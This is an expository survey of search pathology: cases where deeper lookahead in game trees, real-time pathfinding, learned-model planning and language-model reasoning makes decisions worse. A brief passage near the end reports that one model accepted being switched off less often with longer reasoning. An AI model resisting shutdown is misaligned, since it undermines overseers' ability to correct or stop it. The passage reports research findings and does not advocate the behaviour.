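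Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether more iterations could make UCT choose worse. They invented "critical win-loss games", in which every position is won or lost. When the player to move can win, one move picked at random is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. If γ is 0, every move from a won position keeps the win, and if γ is 1, only one does, as in the trees of Nau's theorem with m = 1.

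Most of their games were 50 moves deep. To imitate realistic errors, they drew each position's estimate from the scores that the chess program Stockfish assigns, without searching, to won or lost positions. They generated 500 games for each setting, ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations, and compared its accuracy at each iteration count with its accuracy at 10 iterations.

The critical rate, γ, mattered most. With γ = 1, UCT was pathological for every branching factor, value of c and evaluation tested. With γ = 0.9, the harm was clearest with many moves per position and a large c. With γ = 0.5, it almost disappeared. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) found the same harm at γ = 1 in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep.

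Averaging causes the trouble. Suppose γ is 1, each position has two moves, and the program knows the exact value of every position it visits. The table shows the share of positions that are won for the program at different levels below its winning move and its losing move.

| Levels below the move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
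| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 8 | 33.6% | 33.2% |

A program that looked only at the two moves themselves would always choose correctly. As the tree grows, most of the positions in each average come from the lowest levels, where the two moves look nearly the same. The gap shrinks at each level by a factor of

1 − γ + γ/b,

which is a half here, a tenth with ten moves per position, and three quarters if γ is 0.5 and there are two moves. This fits the finding that high critical rates and many moves do the most harm. The gap never quite closes, so an average over complete levels would still favour the winning move. But a program usually runs out of iterations partway through a level, and in a large tree the luck of which positions it has reached can outweigh so small a gap.

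The averages become useful again if the program concentrates its visits on the best moves for each side, because they then approach the minimax values. A large c delays this by spreading the visits evenly. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with γ = 1 and a budget of N iterations, UCT is pathological even with perfect evaluations if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N)).

For 10,000 iterations, c would have to be at least 233,000, although the values themselves only range from 0 to 1. With c that high, a program's estimates have almost no effect, so the theorem is weak evidence about programs in use. The experiments are better evidence because the harm appeared at much lower values of c.

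None of this contradicts the 2006 proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári that UCT finds the best move as the number of iterations grows without limit. Accuracy could, for example, fall from 80% at 100 iterations to 60% at 100,000 and still reach 100% eventually. A game with two choices at each of 50 moves has over 10¹⁵ possible endings, so 100,000 iterations reach only a tiny part of the tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan also cite a 2007 result by Coquelin and Munos that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

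It is unclear whether real games are unforgiving enough for this to happen. Nguyen and Ramanujan used 20-ply Stockfish searches in place of true values and estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. But they counted every position as won or lost according to which side Stockfish favoured, however slightly. In a drawn position, a move that shifts the score from just above zero to just below it would count as turning a win into a loss, so the estimate may be too high.

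UCT showed few signs of pathology on the board-splitting game, where minimax fails. Nguyen and Ramanujan think UCT's pathology appears only in larger games with a more intricate structure. The critical rate may matter too. With two moves per position, 76.4% of won positions on these boards depend on a single move. This corresponds to γ = 0.76, which is between the settings where UCT was mostly safe and those where it often failed. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning also did badly in the critical win-loss games, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more, even though the estimates took many different values. Fine-grained scores may therefore protect minimax less than the earlier models suggested.

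### What a guarantee would need

The table covers the tests that measured how often each method chose correctly at different depths or budgets.

| Method | Little or no pathology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Board-splitting game, counting squares | Board-splitting game, artificial errors |
| Error-minimizing minimax | Board-splitting game, both evaluation functions, apart from one small dip | None found |
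| UCT | Board-splitting game; critical win-loss games with γ = 0.5 | Critical win-loss games with γ = 1, and some with γ = 0.9 |

Error-minimizing minimax has the best record of avoiding pathology, but only on a narrow range of games, and there is no proof that it always does so. No method that relies only on leaf estimates can be guaranteed to avoid pathology for every game and evaluation function because, as Nau pointed out, a function can be accurate near the top of a tree and misleading further down. Any such method will then make worse choices when it searches deeper.

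If a program keeps its shallow estimates and has accurate information about how reliable each estimate is, including how the errors are related, it meets the conditions of Good's theorem, and further search cannot lower its expected decision quality. Error-minimizing minimax is a rough version of such a program that assumes an error rate and treats errors as independent. Minimax is therefore only part of the cause. Replacing it removed the effect when the program counted squares, but multiplying and averaging can also make decisions worse when a program relies on deeper estimates without checking whether they are better than its shallow ones.

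## Deeper lookahead in pathfinding and puzzles

Search pathology does not need an opponent. It also occurs in programs that steer a character across a map or solve a sliding-tile puzzle.

### Searching while moving

With enough time, a program can plan a whole route before moving. The standard method, A*, finds a shortest route if its estimates are suitable, so pathology cannot arise. Games seldom allow enough time for this. According to Luštrek and Bulitko, the game company BioWare limits planning to 1 to 3 milliseconds for all moving characters combined.

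Real-time heuristic search borrows its solution from game-playing programs. As Korf explains in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, the program looks only a limited distance ahead and commits to each move within a fixed time. For every square at the edge of the area it has searched, it adds the cost of getting there, g, to an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, h:

f = g + h.

It then heads for the square with the lowest f. A simple estimate on a map is the distance to the goal ignoring walls, which is never too high but can be far too low.

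An agent that always followed such estimates could walk back and forth forever in a dead end near the goal, because every way out leads away from it. So the program also learns, by raising its estimate for the current square to match the lowest f it finds whenever that f is higher. For example, if the current square has an estimate of 3, and the best neighbour is one step away with an estimate of 4, the 3 becomes a 5. After enough visits, the dead end looks worse than the way round, and the agent leaves.

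### A wrong turn at depth two

Suppose an agent can step to A or B, and each step has length 1. From A it can continue to A1 or A2, and from B to B1 or B2.

| Square | Cost so far | Estimated remaining cost | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| A1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| A2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

At depth one, the agent compares A's estimate of 4 with B's estimate of 5 and correctly moves to A. At depth two, B2 has the lowest estimated total, 5, so the agent wrongly moves to B. The estimate for B2 may be too low because B2 is close to the goal but behind a wall.

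The estimates at depth two are more accurate on average. Both estimates at depth one are 2 too low, while three of the four at depth two are exact and the other is 4 too low, an average error of 1. But the agent acts on the lowest estimate, and the one large error makes B2 the lowest.

In 2003, Bulitko and three colleagues became the first to demonstrate pathology without an opponent, using a two-level tree designed to produce it. The agent's two moves had true costs of 1 and 1.02. It chose the worse move 46.1% of the time at depth one and 48.6% at depth two. The extra errors did little harm because the moves were almost equally good.

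Luštrek explains why in *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*. The better move led to one good continuation and one much worse one, while the other move led to two continuations of nearly equal cost. When two estimates are close together, either can turn out to be the lower one, which pulls the minimum down. A much worse continuation rarely has this effect, so the deeper search underestimated the cost of the worse move more. When Luštrek raised the bad continuation's cost, the error rate at depth two rose to 50.7%, worse than chance. When he lowered that cost to match the good continuation's, the rate fell to 42.6% and the pathology disappeared.

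Bulitko also observed pathology in the 8-puzzle, using estimates from a neural network.

### Maps from commercial games

In 2008, Luštrek and Bulitko looked for search pathology on five maps from a commercial role-playing game. They generated 1,000 problems with shortest routes of length 90 to 100 and solved each one at every lookahead depth from one to ten. Their agent used LRTS, an algorithm from Bulitko and Lee's *Learning in Real-Time Search* (2006).

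They defined a problem's degree of pathology as the number of times the route gets longer when the depth increases by one. Ten depths allow nine comparisons, so the degree ranges from 0 to 9. For example, route lengths of 120, 130, 125 and 140 at depths one to four would add 2 to the degree. The degree was at least 1 in 92.8% of problems, and the most common degrees were 2 and 3.

The 92.8% is less alarming than it sounds because an increase of any size counts. If route lengths varied at random, regardless of depth, almost every problem would show at least one increase, and the average degree would be 4.5. A degree of 2 or 3 means that deeper search did no harm in most of the comparisons.

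Average route lengths are better evidence of harm. Luštrek and Bulitko's earlier *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (2006) reports them for 1,000 problems with the start and goal between 1 and 100 apart.

| Search depth | Average route length | Squares examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 226.4 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 227.4 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 199.6 | 126.4 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 146.3 |

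Looking two steps ahead instead of one made the average route 29% longer. Beyond depth five, more lookahead mostly helped, but at depth ten the agent still took routes 7% longer than at depth one, although it examined almost 19 times as many squares per move. Search pathology therefore appears in the average results, not only in particular problems. Luštrek later described the effect in pathfinding as "common, but not very strong", which fits the degrees of pathology better than it fits these averages.

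Just over 60% of the problems in the earlier study were pathological, compared with over 90% in the 2008 study. The shorter distances in the earlier study may explain the difference, since an agent has fewer chances to make a mistake on a short path.

### Why the shallow searches did so well

To check whether the maps caused the harm, Luštrek and Bulitko placed the agent on individual squares and looked only at its first move, without any learning. Only 3.9% of squares were pathological, meaning that the agent chose an optimal move at some depth and a suboptimal one at the next depth. So most of the harm must have come from something that happens over a whole journey.

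They then tested possible causes separately. The table shows the share of problems in which suboptimal moves became more common at least once as depth increased. The 2006 figures ignore increases of 9% or less, to reduce the influence of chance.

| Test | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary journeys | 57.7% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary journeys, judged without learning | 20.2% | 70.4% |
| Journeys with a new search after every move | 13.1% | 34.7% |
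| First moves from squares visited on the journeys | 6.3% | 23.2% |
| First moves from random squares | 4.3% | 16.9% |

The last two rows show that the agent tended to visit slightly more troublesome squares than average, which explains little of the total.

Learning explains more of the pathology. An agent that didn't learn could get stuck, so the researchers let the agent learn as usual but also recorded the move it would have made at each square with its original estimates. Pathology was less common when they judged those moves instead of the ones the agent actually made. An agent that looks only a short way ahead returns to the same squares more often, so it benefits more from the estimates it has already corrected.

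Luštrek and Bulitko tried to even out this advantage by updating every square inside the search area, not just the agent's own. Routes became 2.5 to 4.3 times shorter at depths above one, but 93.3% of problems were still pathological. Because the agent now returned to corrected squares less often, the benefit of learning fell even more steeply with depth. This result is consistent with their explanation, but the test did not equalize learning as they intended.

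The largest reduction came from searching more often. LRTS normally walks to its chosen square before it searches again. Over 100 moves, an agent with a search depth of one searches 100 times, while an agent with a depth of ten searches about 10 times. The deeper agent sees further, but it also takes ten steps after each search without learning what a new search along the way would reveal. A fair test of depth therefore has to hold the frequency of searching constant.

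At depths above one, the agent's routes were 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter when it searched after every move. If the same held for the 2006 problems, even the longest average in the table above, 227.4, would fall to about 152, and every depth above one would produce shorter routes on average than depth one. The two studies used different problems, so this is only a rough indication that the average loss came from committing to many moves at a time rather than from lookahead itself.

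At depth ten, searching after every move increased the number of squares examined per move by a factor of 10.8. Luštrek and Bulitko suggested looking for a way to tell when a new search is needed, so that the agent neither goes too long without searching nor searches after every move.

### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

Designers usually want estimates to be admissible (never too high), because A* then finds a shortest route. They also want the estimates to be consistent, meaning that those for any two squares never differ by more than the travel distance between them. Researchers disagree about whether these properties protect a search that stops early.

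Luštrek generated 100,000 small random trees, with 100 sets of estimates for each. Pathology was less likely when the estimated total cost never fell along a path, as is always the case with consistent estimates. Whether the estimates were too low or too high made little difference, except that low ones did better in some of the consistent cases. Later papers summarize this as showing that consistent, admissible estimates prevent pathology, but that is too strong, because Bulitko's tree was pathological with estimates that were both.

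In 2006, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko came to the opposite conclusion about admissibility. They computed the exact number of moves needed to solve each position of the 8-puzzle, then added random errors to get pessimistic estimates or subtracted them to get optimistic ones. The pessimistic estimates led to better play. Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams, in *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, compared searches of depth five and depth one using estimates built the same way. Pathology was weakest with pessimistic estimates, stronger with estimates that could err in either direction, and strongest with optimistic ones. Tavčar (2012), in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, found the same order in tests on 10,000 random mazes per setting, which judged only the agent's first move.

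The advantage of pessimism comes from choosing the lowest estimate. Suppose several squares are 10 steps from the goal, and each estimate is off by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4.

| Squares compared | Average error of the lowest optimistic estimate | Average error of the lowest pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

A deeper search compares more squares, which makes it more likely to act on a very inaccurate estimate if the estimates are optimistic, and on a very accurate one if they are pessimistic. An error shared by every move would cancel out when the agent compared them, so the table exaggerates the effect on decisions. But a pessimistic estimate, which is never too low, also guarantees a route at least that short. If it is 6, there is a route of 6 steps or fewer, whereas with an optimistic estimate of 6, the shortest route could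 be 60 steps.

The two sets of results are partly compatible. Along the best route, the true total cost is the same at every step. If the estimates are consistent and never too high, the estimated total never falls along that route and never exceeds the true total, so searching deeper gives better information about it. Sadikov and Bratko gave each position its own random error, which generally destroys consistency and removes this improvement. The effect of choosing the lowest estimate remains, and it favours pessimistic estimates.

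Luštrek's results still conflict with those from the puzzle and the mazes, where the direction of the errors mattered. He found that it hardly mattered when the estimates were inconsistent. Most of his trees had only four positions at the bottom, too few for choosing the lowest estimate to have much effect. However, he reports similar results from some larger trees, so tree size may not fully explain the difference.

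Results on the game maps only weakly support pessimism. Luštrek and Bulitko replaced each estimate that was too low with one that was too high by the same amount. The share of problems with longer routes at some greater depth fell from 92.8% to 86.2%, but the share with a degree of at least 4 rose from 18.0% to 54.8%. Many of the increases may have been small, since the degree does not measure their size and the routes were nearly optimal, 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter than before. Updating every square in the search area keeps the estimates consistent, but pathology on the maps was as common as before.

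Pessimistic estimates are also harder to obtain. A program can get an optimistic estimate by ignoring the walls, but to be sure an estimate isn't too low, it needs something like the length of a known route. The researchers made their pessimistic estimates from the exact answers, which a program in use would not have.

### Choosing a depth for each place

Another remedy is to choose the depth according to where the agent is. In the 2006 experiment, the best single depth was one, which gave an average route length of 175.4. Choosing the best depth for each problem reduced this by 38.5%, to 107.9.

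The researchers then calculated the best depth for every starting square on one map with 8,743 squares and a fixed goal. To save computation, they also tried grouping neighbouring squares into regions and using the best depth for one central square throughout each region. Except when the depth was fixed, the agent could change it at each move.

| How the agent chose its depth | Average route length |
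|---|---|
| Always one | 253.2 |
| Best depth for each of 8,743 squares | 113.3 |
| Best depth for each of 783 regions | 129.2 |
| Best depth for each of 58 regions | 169.3 |
| Best depth for each of 12 regions | 235.7 |

With 58 regions, routes were still a third shorter than with the best fixed depth. If the goal can be anywhere, this needs calculations for only 0.004% of the pairs of squares on the map. But the program has to try all ten depths beforehand to find which works best, so the method helps only on maps known before play starts.

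### Backing up beliefs instead of numbers

An agent can also track how uncertain its estimates are. *Real-Time Planning as Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Mitchell, Ruml and colleagues) uses an example from Pemberton and Korf to show why this matters. An agent can move to B1 at a cost of 0.49 or to B2 at a cost of 0.51. From B1 it can continue at a cost of 0.30 or 0.50, and from B2 by either of two steps that cost 0.35 each. Each of these four steps leads to two possible final steps, with costs drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The agent will see those final costs after its first move.

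The lowest-cost known path goes through B1 and costs 0.79 so far, compared with 0.86 through B2, so an ordinary search chooses B1. But several fairly good options can be worth more than a single option that looks better, and B2 has the lower average total. At B2 the agent can choose the lowest-cost of four final steps, which adds 0.2 on average, for a total of 1.06. The total through B1 is 1.066, because one of its two continuations costs too much to be of much use.

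Mitchell and colleagues built an algorithm called Nancy that represents each cost estimate as a probability distribution. It raises the optimistic estimate by the expected error and makes the distribution wider where that error is larger. It then gives each position the distribution of the next step with the lowest expected cost. It also uses the distributions to decide where to search, examining the position that should most reduce the expected regret of choosing the move that currently looks best.

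They tested the algorithm on random trees and on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle, a larger version of the 8-puzzle. When the algorithm could examine 1,000 positions per decision, its puzzle solutions went over the optimal cost by only 65% of the excess produced by a version that always examined the position with the lowest f. They also tried a rule that assumes the agent will know the true cost of every option by the time it has to choose. This works well when only one level of the tree remains hidden, but it did badly in longer problems, where the agent never learns that much.

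These comparisons let each method examine the same number of positions, but Nancy's calculations take longer, so the methods did not have equal computing time. Mitchell and colleagues also did not test whether searching further ever made the algorithm's decisions worse. Their results show that an agent can make better use of a search by allowing for errors, but not that doing so eliminates the pathology.

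Allowing for errors also requires knowing how large they are. Nancy originally used a normal distribution to model them. In *Beliefs We Can Believe in*, Fickert, Gu and colleagues (2020) replaced this distribution with data from earlier searches on similar problems. *Real-time Planning as Data-driven Decision-making* (2020) shows how the errors vary from one planning problem to another.

### Planning with a learned model

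So far the agent has known exactly what each move would do. A robot, or a program that learns a task from experience, may have to plan with a learned model that predicts the results of its actions. Each predicted step starts from the one before, so errors accumulate. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, all ten steps of a ten-step prediction will be right about 60% of the time, and all twenty steps of a twenty-step prediction about 36%.

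This can make a longer horizon harmful. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 now or pursue a reward of 1 that its model predicts twenty steps ahead. The agent gets nothing if any step of the prediction is wrong, and the whole prediction is right 36% of the time. An agent that looks only ten steps ahead doesn't see the larger reward and takes the 0.5. An agent that looks twenty steps ahead and treats the prediction as certain pursues the larger reward and gets 0.36 on average. If it accounted for the model's errors, it could look just as far, value the distant reward at 0.36 and take the 0.5. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2015 that the best planning horizon depends on how accurate the model is.

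Researchers can easily confuse the effects of model error with those of planning time. In *Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues ruled out model error by giving a version of the AlphaZero algorithm a perfect model of three control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. AlphaZero plans before each move and uses the results to train a neural network, which then guides later planning. The researchers fixed the total computing time for each task and varied the number of simulated lines of play per move. AlphaZero did best with 8 simulations per move on the pole task and 32 on the other two, and did worse with more.

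More planning per move left less time for practice. On a driving task, the program completed 332 practice runs with 32 simulations per move, but only 93 with 128. The loss might disappear with unlimited time, so this doesn't show that the extra planning made any particular decision worse. Moerland and colleagues note that a 2019 comparison by Wang and others found a similar pattern with learned models, where model errors could be the cause. Moerland and colleagues found that the pattern can also occur with a perfect model.

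## Experiments that make language models reason for longer

Researchers can set the depth of a game search exactly but can control the length of a language model's reasoning only indirectly. They can ask for a certain number of tokens, change an effort setting, or make the model continue when it would otherwise stop.

### Asking for more tokens

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. The final version, from December 2025, covers nine models: three Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three models with publicly downloadable weights (Qwen3 32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1).

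In the controlled condition, the researchers gave the model a budget of up to 16,384 reasoning tokens and prompted it to use all of them, with phrases such as "think harder". For a budget of zero, they switched thinking off. OpenAI's models don't allow that, so for those they used the low, medium and high effort settings. Each model answered every question three times at each budget. None followed the budgets exactly, but they all wrote more when asked for more.

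In the natural condition, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and did not mention a budget. The model answered each question five times, and the researchers ranked the answers from shortest to longest reasoning. They then compared accuracy between ranks across all questions. Each question appears once at every rank, so the long answers do not contain a larger share of hard questions. But the model still chooses how long to reason, and a reader of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* objected on the forum LessWrong that confusion could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. Confusion is much less of a problem in the controlled condition, which averages over all the answers at a given budget.

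In one very easy task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, and has to count the fruits. Before the question, the researchers inserted one to five distracting statements, such as a riddle that gives a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. They generated 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors and 2,500 with Python snippets.

With little or no reasoning, all the models got nearly all of the mathematical version right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from near 100% to about 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural condition. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady, perhaps because it wrote less on this task than the other two.

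With the Python distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell from near 100% to about 80% in the controlled condition, while o3 improved as it reasoned for longer. But o3 was still less accurate than Opus 4 was after its decline, so a model that gains from longer reasoning can be the worse choice.

The models' written reasoning suggests what went wrong. They usually started with the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. They also tried to use everything in the prompt, which would be sensible on most questions. Distractors unrelated to counting or calculation did little harm. When the distractors were remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases, the three models tested lost at most about two percentage points.

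Some questions resembled a famous puzzle but asked something trivial. One mentions a room in which there is a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on these questions with larger reasoning budgets, and often began by naming the paradox that the question resembled. In the controlled condition, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognize, so o3 was less likely to apply a memorized solution.

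### Predicting grades and solving puzzles

In another task, the models predicted the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as how long they studied and slept. Study time correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73, while sleep correlated only weakly, at −0.10.

Without thinking, Claude Opus 4's predicted grades had a correlation of 0.43 with study time and 0.30 with sleep. At the largest reasoning budget, these correlations were 0.22 and 0.57. Longer reasoning led the model to adopt a plausible theory that was wrong for these students. When the prompt included 16 other students with their real grades, the correlation with study time stayed between 0.84 and 0.88 at every budget. Such examples stopped the decline in every model except o3-mini.

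Telling the models what to look for was less effective. In a follow-up test, the researchers told them that study time is often the strongest predictor of academic results. Most still got worse with more reasoning, because they relied too heavily on study time and neglected other useful facts, such as stress.

In the harder logic puzzles, the model has to work out from a long list of clues who sits where, what each person eats, and so on, in grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. In the natural condition, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers, but in the controlled condition, larger budgets helped four models and had no clear effect on the rest. The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek R1, since the main text reports a pronounced decline in the controlled condition but the summary table and an appendix do not.

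In the shortest natural answers, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept doubting earlier deductions. A model that is struggling will write more, so the extra length may be a result of the difficulty. The controlled results support this interpretation, because asking the same models to reason for longer on the same puzzles did not generally make them worse.

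The table shows how many of the nine models clearly got worse with longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues counted a model as worse only if its accuracy fell by more than two percentage points, or its error rose comparably for the grades, and the margins of error did not overlap.

| Task | Controlled condition | Natural condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with distracting mathematics | 3 | 7 |
| Counting with distracting code | 3 | 2 |
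| Predicting grades without examples | 4 | 2 |
| Predicting grades with examples | 1 | 1 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 9 |

The controlled condition is better evidence that longer reasoning causes the harm. In that condition, performance clearly declined in 11 of 45 combinations of model and task. On the two counting tasks, only the three Claude models got clearly worse.

The controlled prompt could itself cause some of the decline, because telling a model to use thousands of tokens implies that the question is difficult. The researchers therefore also tried a prompt that let the model use less than its full budget. The Claude models still got worse on the questions with distracting mathematics. On the grades, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined less than before. On the logic puzzles, the milder prompt stabilized o3's performance, but o3-mini, which had improved with larger budgets under the original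 prompt, now got worse. The pressure to fill the budget thus explains only part of the harm.

### How far the results apply

Gema and colleagues built or selected these tasks to show inverse scaling, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant information added, the three models they tested kept their accuracy as reasoning budgets grew. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems whatever the budget, so the experiment barely tested long reasoning on arithmetic.

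The researchers also tested models on nine tasks from an earlier competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger language models had done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning mostly helped on these tasks or made no difference. Larger models and models that reason for longer are evidently misled by different things.

The counting questions are artificial, since people rarely add a probability riddle to a simple counting question. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 200 more natural questions with fluent, plausible distractors. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still got worse as their reasoning budgets grew. A document search that returns loosely related pages could create a similar situation, but this experiment did not test that.

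The study also included 15 sets of questions about behaviour relevant to safety. In the set about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this in 60% of its answers without reasoning and 47% with long reasoning. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. Most other results were flat or erratic. The answers are models' statements about themselves and can't be checked against a correct answer, so these changes are not evidence of worse decisions in the sense used here.

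### Making a model continue

A more forceful method is to intervene when a model tries to finish. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, s1-32B, on 1,000 worked solutions. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers could block the stop signal and add the word "Wait" to its text. In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question and finds three.

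Researchers made a model reason for longer by blocking its stop signal. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems, and levelled off once they had blocked the signal six times. The model sometimes fell into repetitive loops instead of reasoning further.

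The inserted word made some difference. The researchers blocked the stop signal twice and compared several continuations, three of which the table shows.

| Continuation | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the model stops as usual | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Stop blocked, nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Stop blocked, "Wait" added | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

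When the model had to reason for longer without an added word, it correctly answered 14 fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems and about 5 fewer of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. With "Wait" added, its scores did not fall overall. These differences are small, but they suggest that what the model does with the extra tokens matters as well as how many it gets.

*s1* became known for a graph in which accuracy rises steadily with reasoning length. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of that rise to the other half of the method, cutting the model off early, which lowers accuracy because the model has to answer before it has finished. Beyond the model's normal stopping point, results were erratic, with accuracy rising after the fourth "Wait" and falling after the fifth. Such a curve is therefore weak evidence about whether a model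 would benefit from reasoning for longer than it normally does.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, continued well past that point. They used three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, and they kept adding "Wait". Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on three sets of mathematics problems. The smallest model gave these results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

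| Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 (normal stopping point) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

The fall of 17 percentage points from the peak is harm in the strict sense, and it occurred on a standard test that wasn't designed to cause it. Producing the fall took about forty times as many tokens as the model normally uses.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by saying that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified version, answers are points on a line that follow a normal distribution, and the reward is highest at one target point and falls off around it in a bell curve. If D is the distance from the average answer to the target, and s² is the variance of the answers plus that of the reward curve, then

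average reward = exp(−D² / 2s²) / √(2πs²).

Suppose the average answer is a distance D = 3 from the target, and the answers have standard deviation s. If s is 1.4, nearly all the answers miss the target and the average reward is about 0.03. If s is 3, more answers land near the target and the reward rises to 0.08. If s is 10, the answers are so spread out that the reward falls to 0.04. Increasing s raises the average reward up to a point, even though the average answer stays the same distance from the target.

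As evidence, the researchers sampled many final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers are more spread out. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as average reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They conclude that randomness creates the illusion of early gains. This is hard to believe for arithmetic, where a model that merely varied its answers more would rarely hit the one correct number, so the improvement in accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3% probably includes real corrections. The rise in entropy also fits other explanations of the later decline, because a model whose reasoning goes wrong will give more varied wrong answers, whatever the cause.

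Forced continuation is also unlike anything in normal use. Gema and colleagues object that the inserted words do not reflect natural overthinking. A model that has solved a problem correctly may treat "Wait" as a hint that it made a mistake, and after ten such hints it may abandon the correct answer. The experiment would then measure how easily repeated hints make the model change its answer. Ghosal and colleagues also note that they did not test larger models.

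Exceeding a model's length limit can also look like overthinking. When Muennighoff and colleagues told s1-32B to use up to 512 steps, its responses to 12 of the 30 AIME problems exceeded the maximum length the model can handle, and accuracy dropped sharply. On those problems, the model may never have reached an answer for further reasoning to make worse.

### Using the same tokens differently

Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether they could avoid the harm by dividing the tokens among several independent solutions and taking the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens in total on GSM8K, the smallest model did 10.1% better with this voting method than with its normal reasoning, while one long chain of the same total length made it 11.8% worse. In all their tests, voting maintained or improved accuracy as the token budget grew.

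A vote among separate solutions works better than one long chain if the solutions' errors are at least partly independent. Suppose each solution is right 70% of the time, the errors are independent, and all wrong solutions give the same answer, which is the worst case for a vote. A majority vote among three solutions is then right 78% of the time. In a single chain, an early mistake can influence everything that follows, and an inserted "Wait" can disrupt reasoning that was already correct.

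Different training can also stop longer reasoning from reducing accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and a model with standard reinforcement learning gave erratic results with no clear benefit from length. After the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%, so the earlier harm had come from how the models had learned to reason. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

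### Thinking switched on and effort turned up

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with and without thinking on two tests of factual knowledge. SimpleQA consists of short questions, and FRAMES questions require a model to combine several facts. A model can also decline to answer, so the shares of right and wrong answers do not add up to 100%.

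| Model | Test | Right answers, without → with thinking | False answers, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | FRAMES | 22.0% → 47.1% | 61.9% → 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FRAMES | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% |

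Thinking raised the share of right answers in every row. But on SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave many more false answers, because it declined fewer questions. If a right answer earns one point and a false answer loses one, its net score fell from −16.5 to −25.7 points per 100 questions, so thinking made its decisions worse by that measure. In the other five rows, thinking improved both accuracy and net score.

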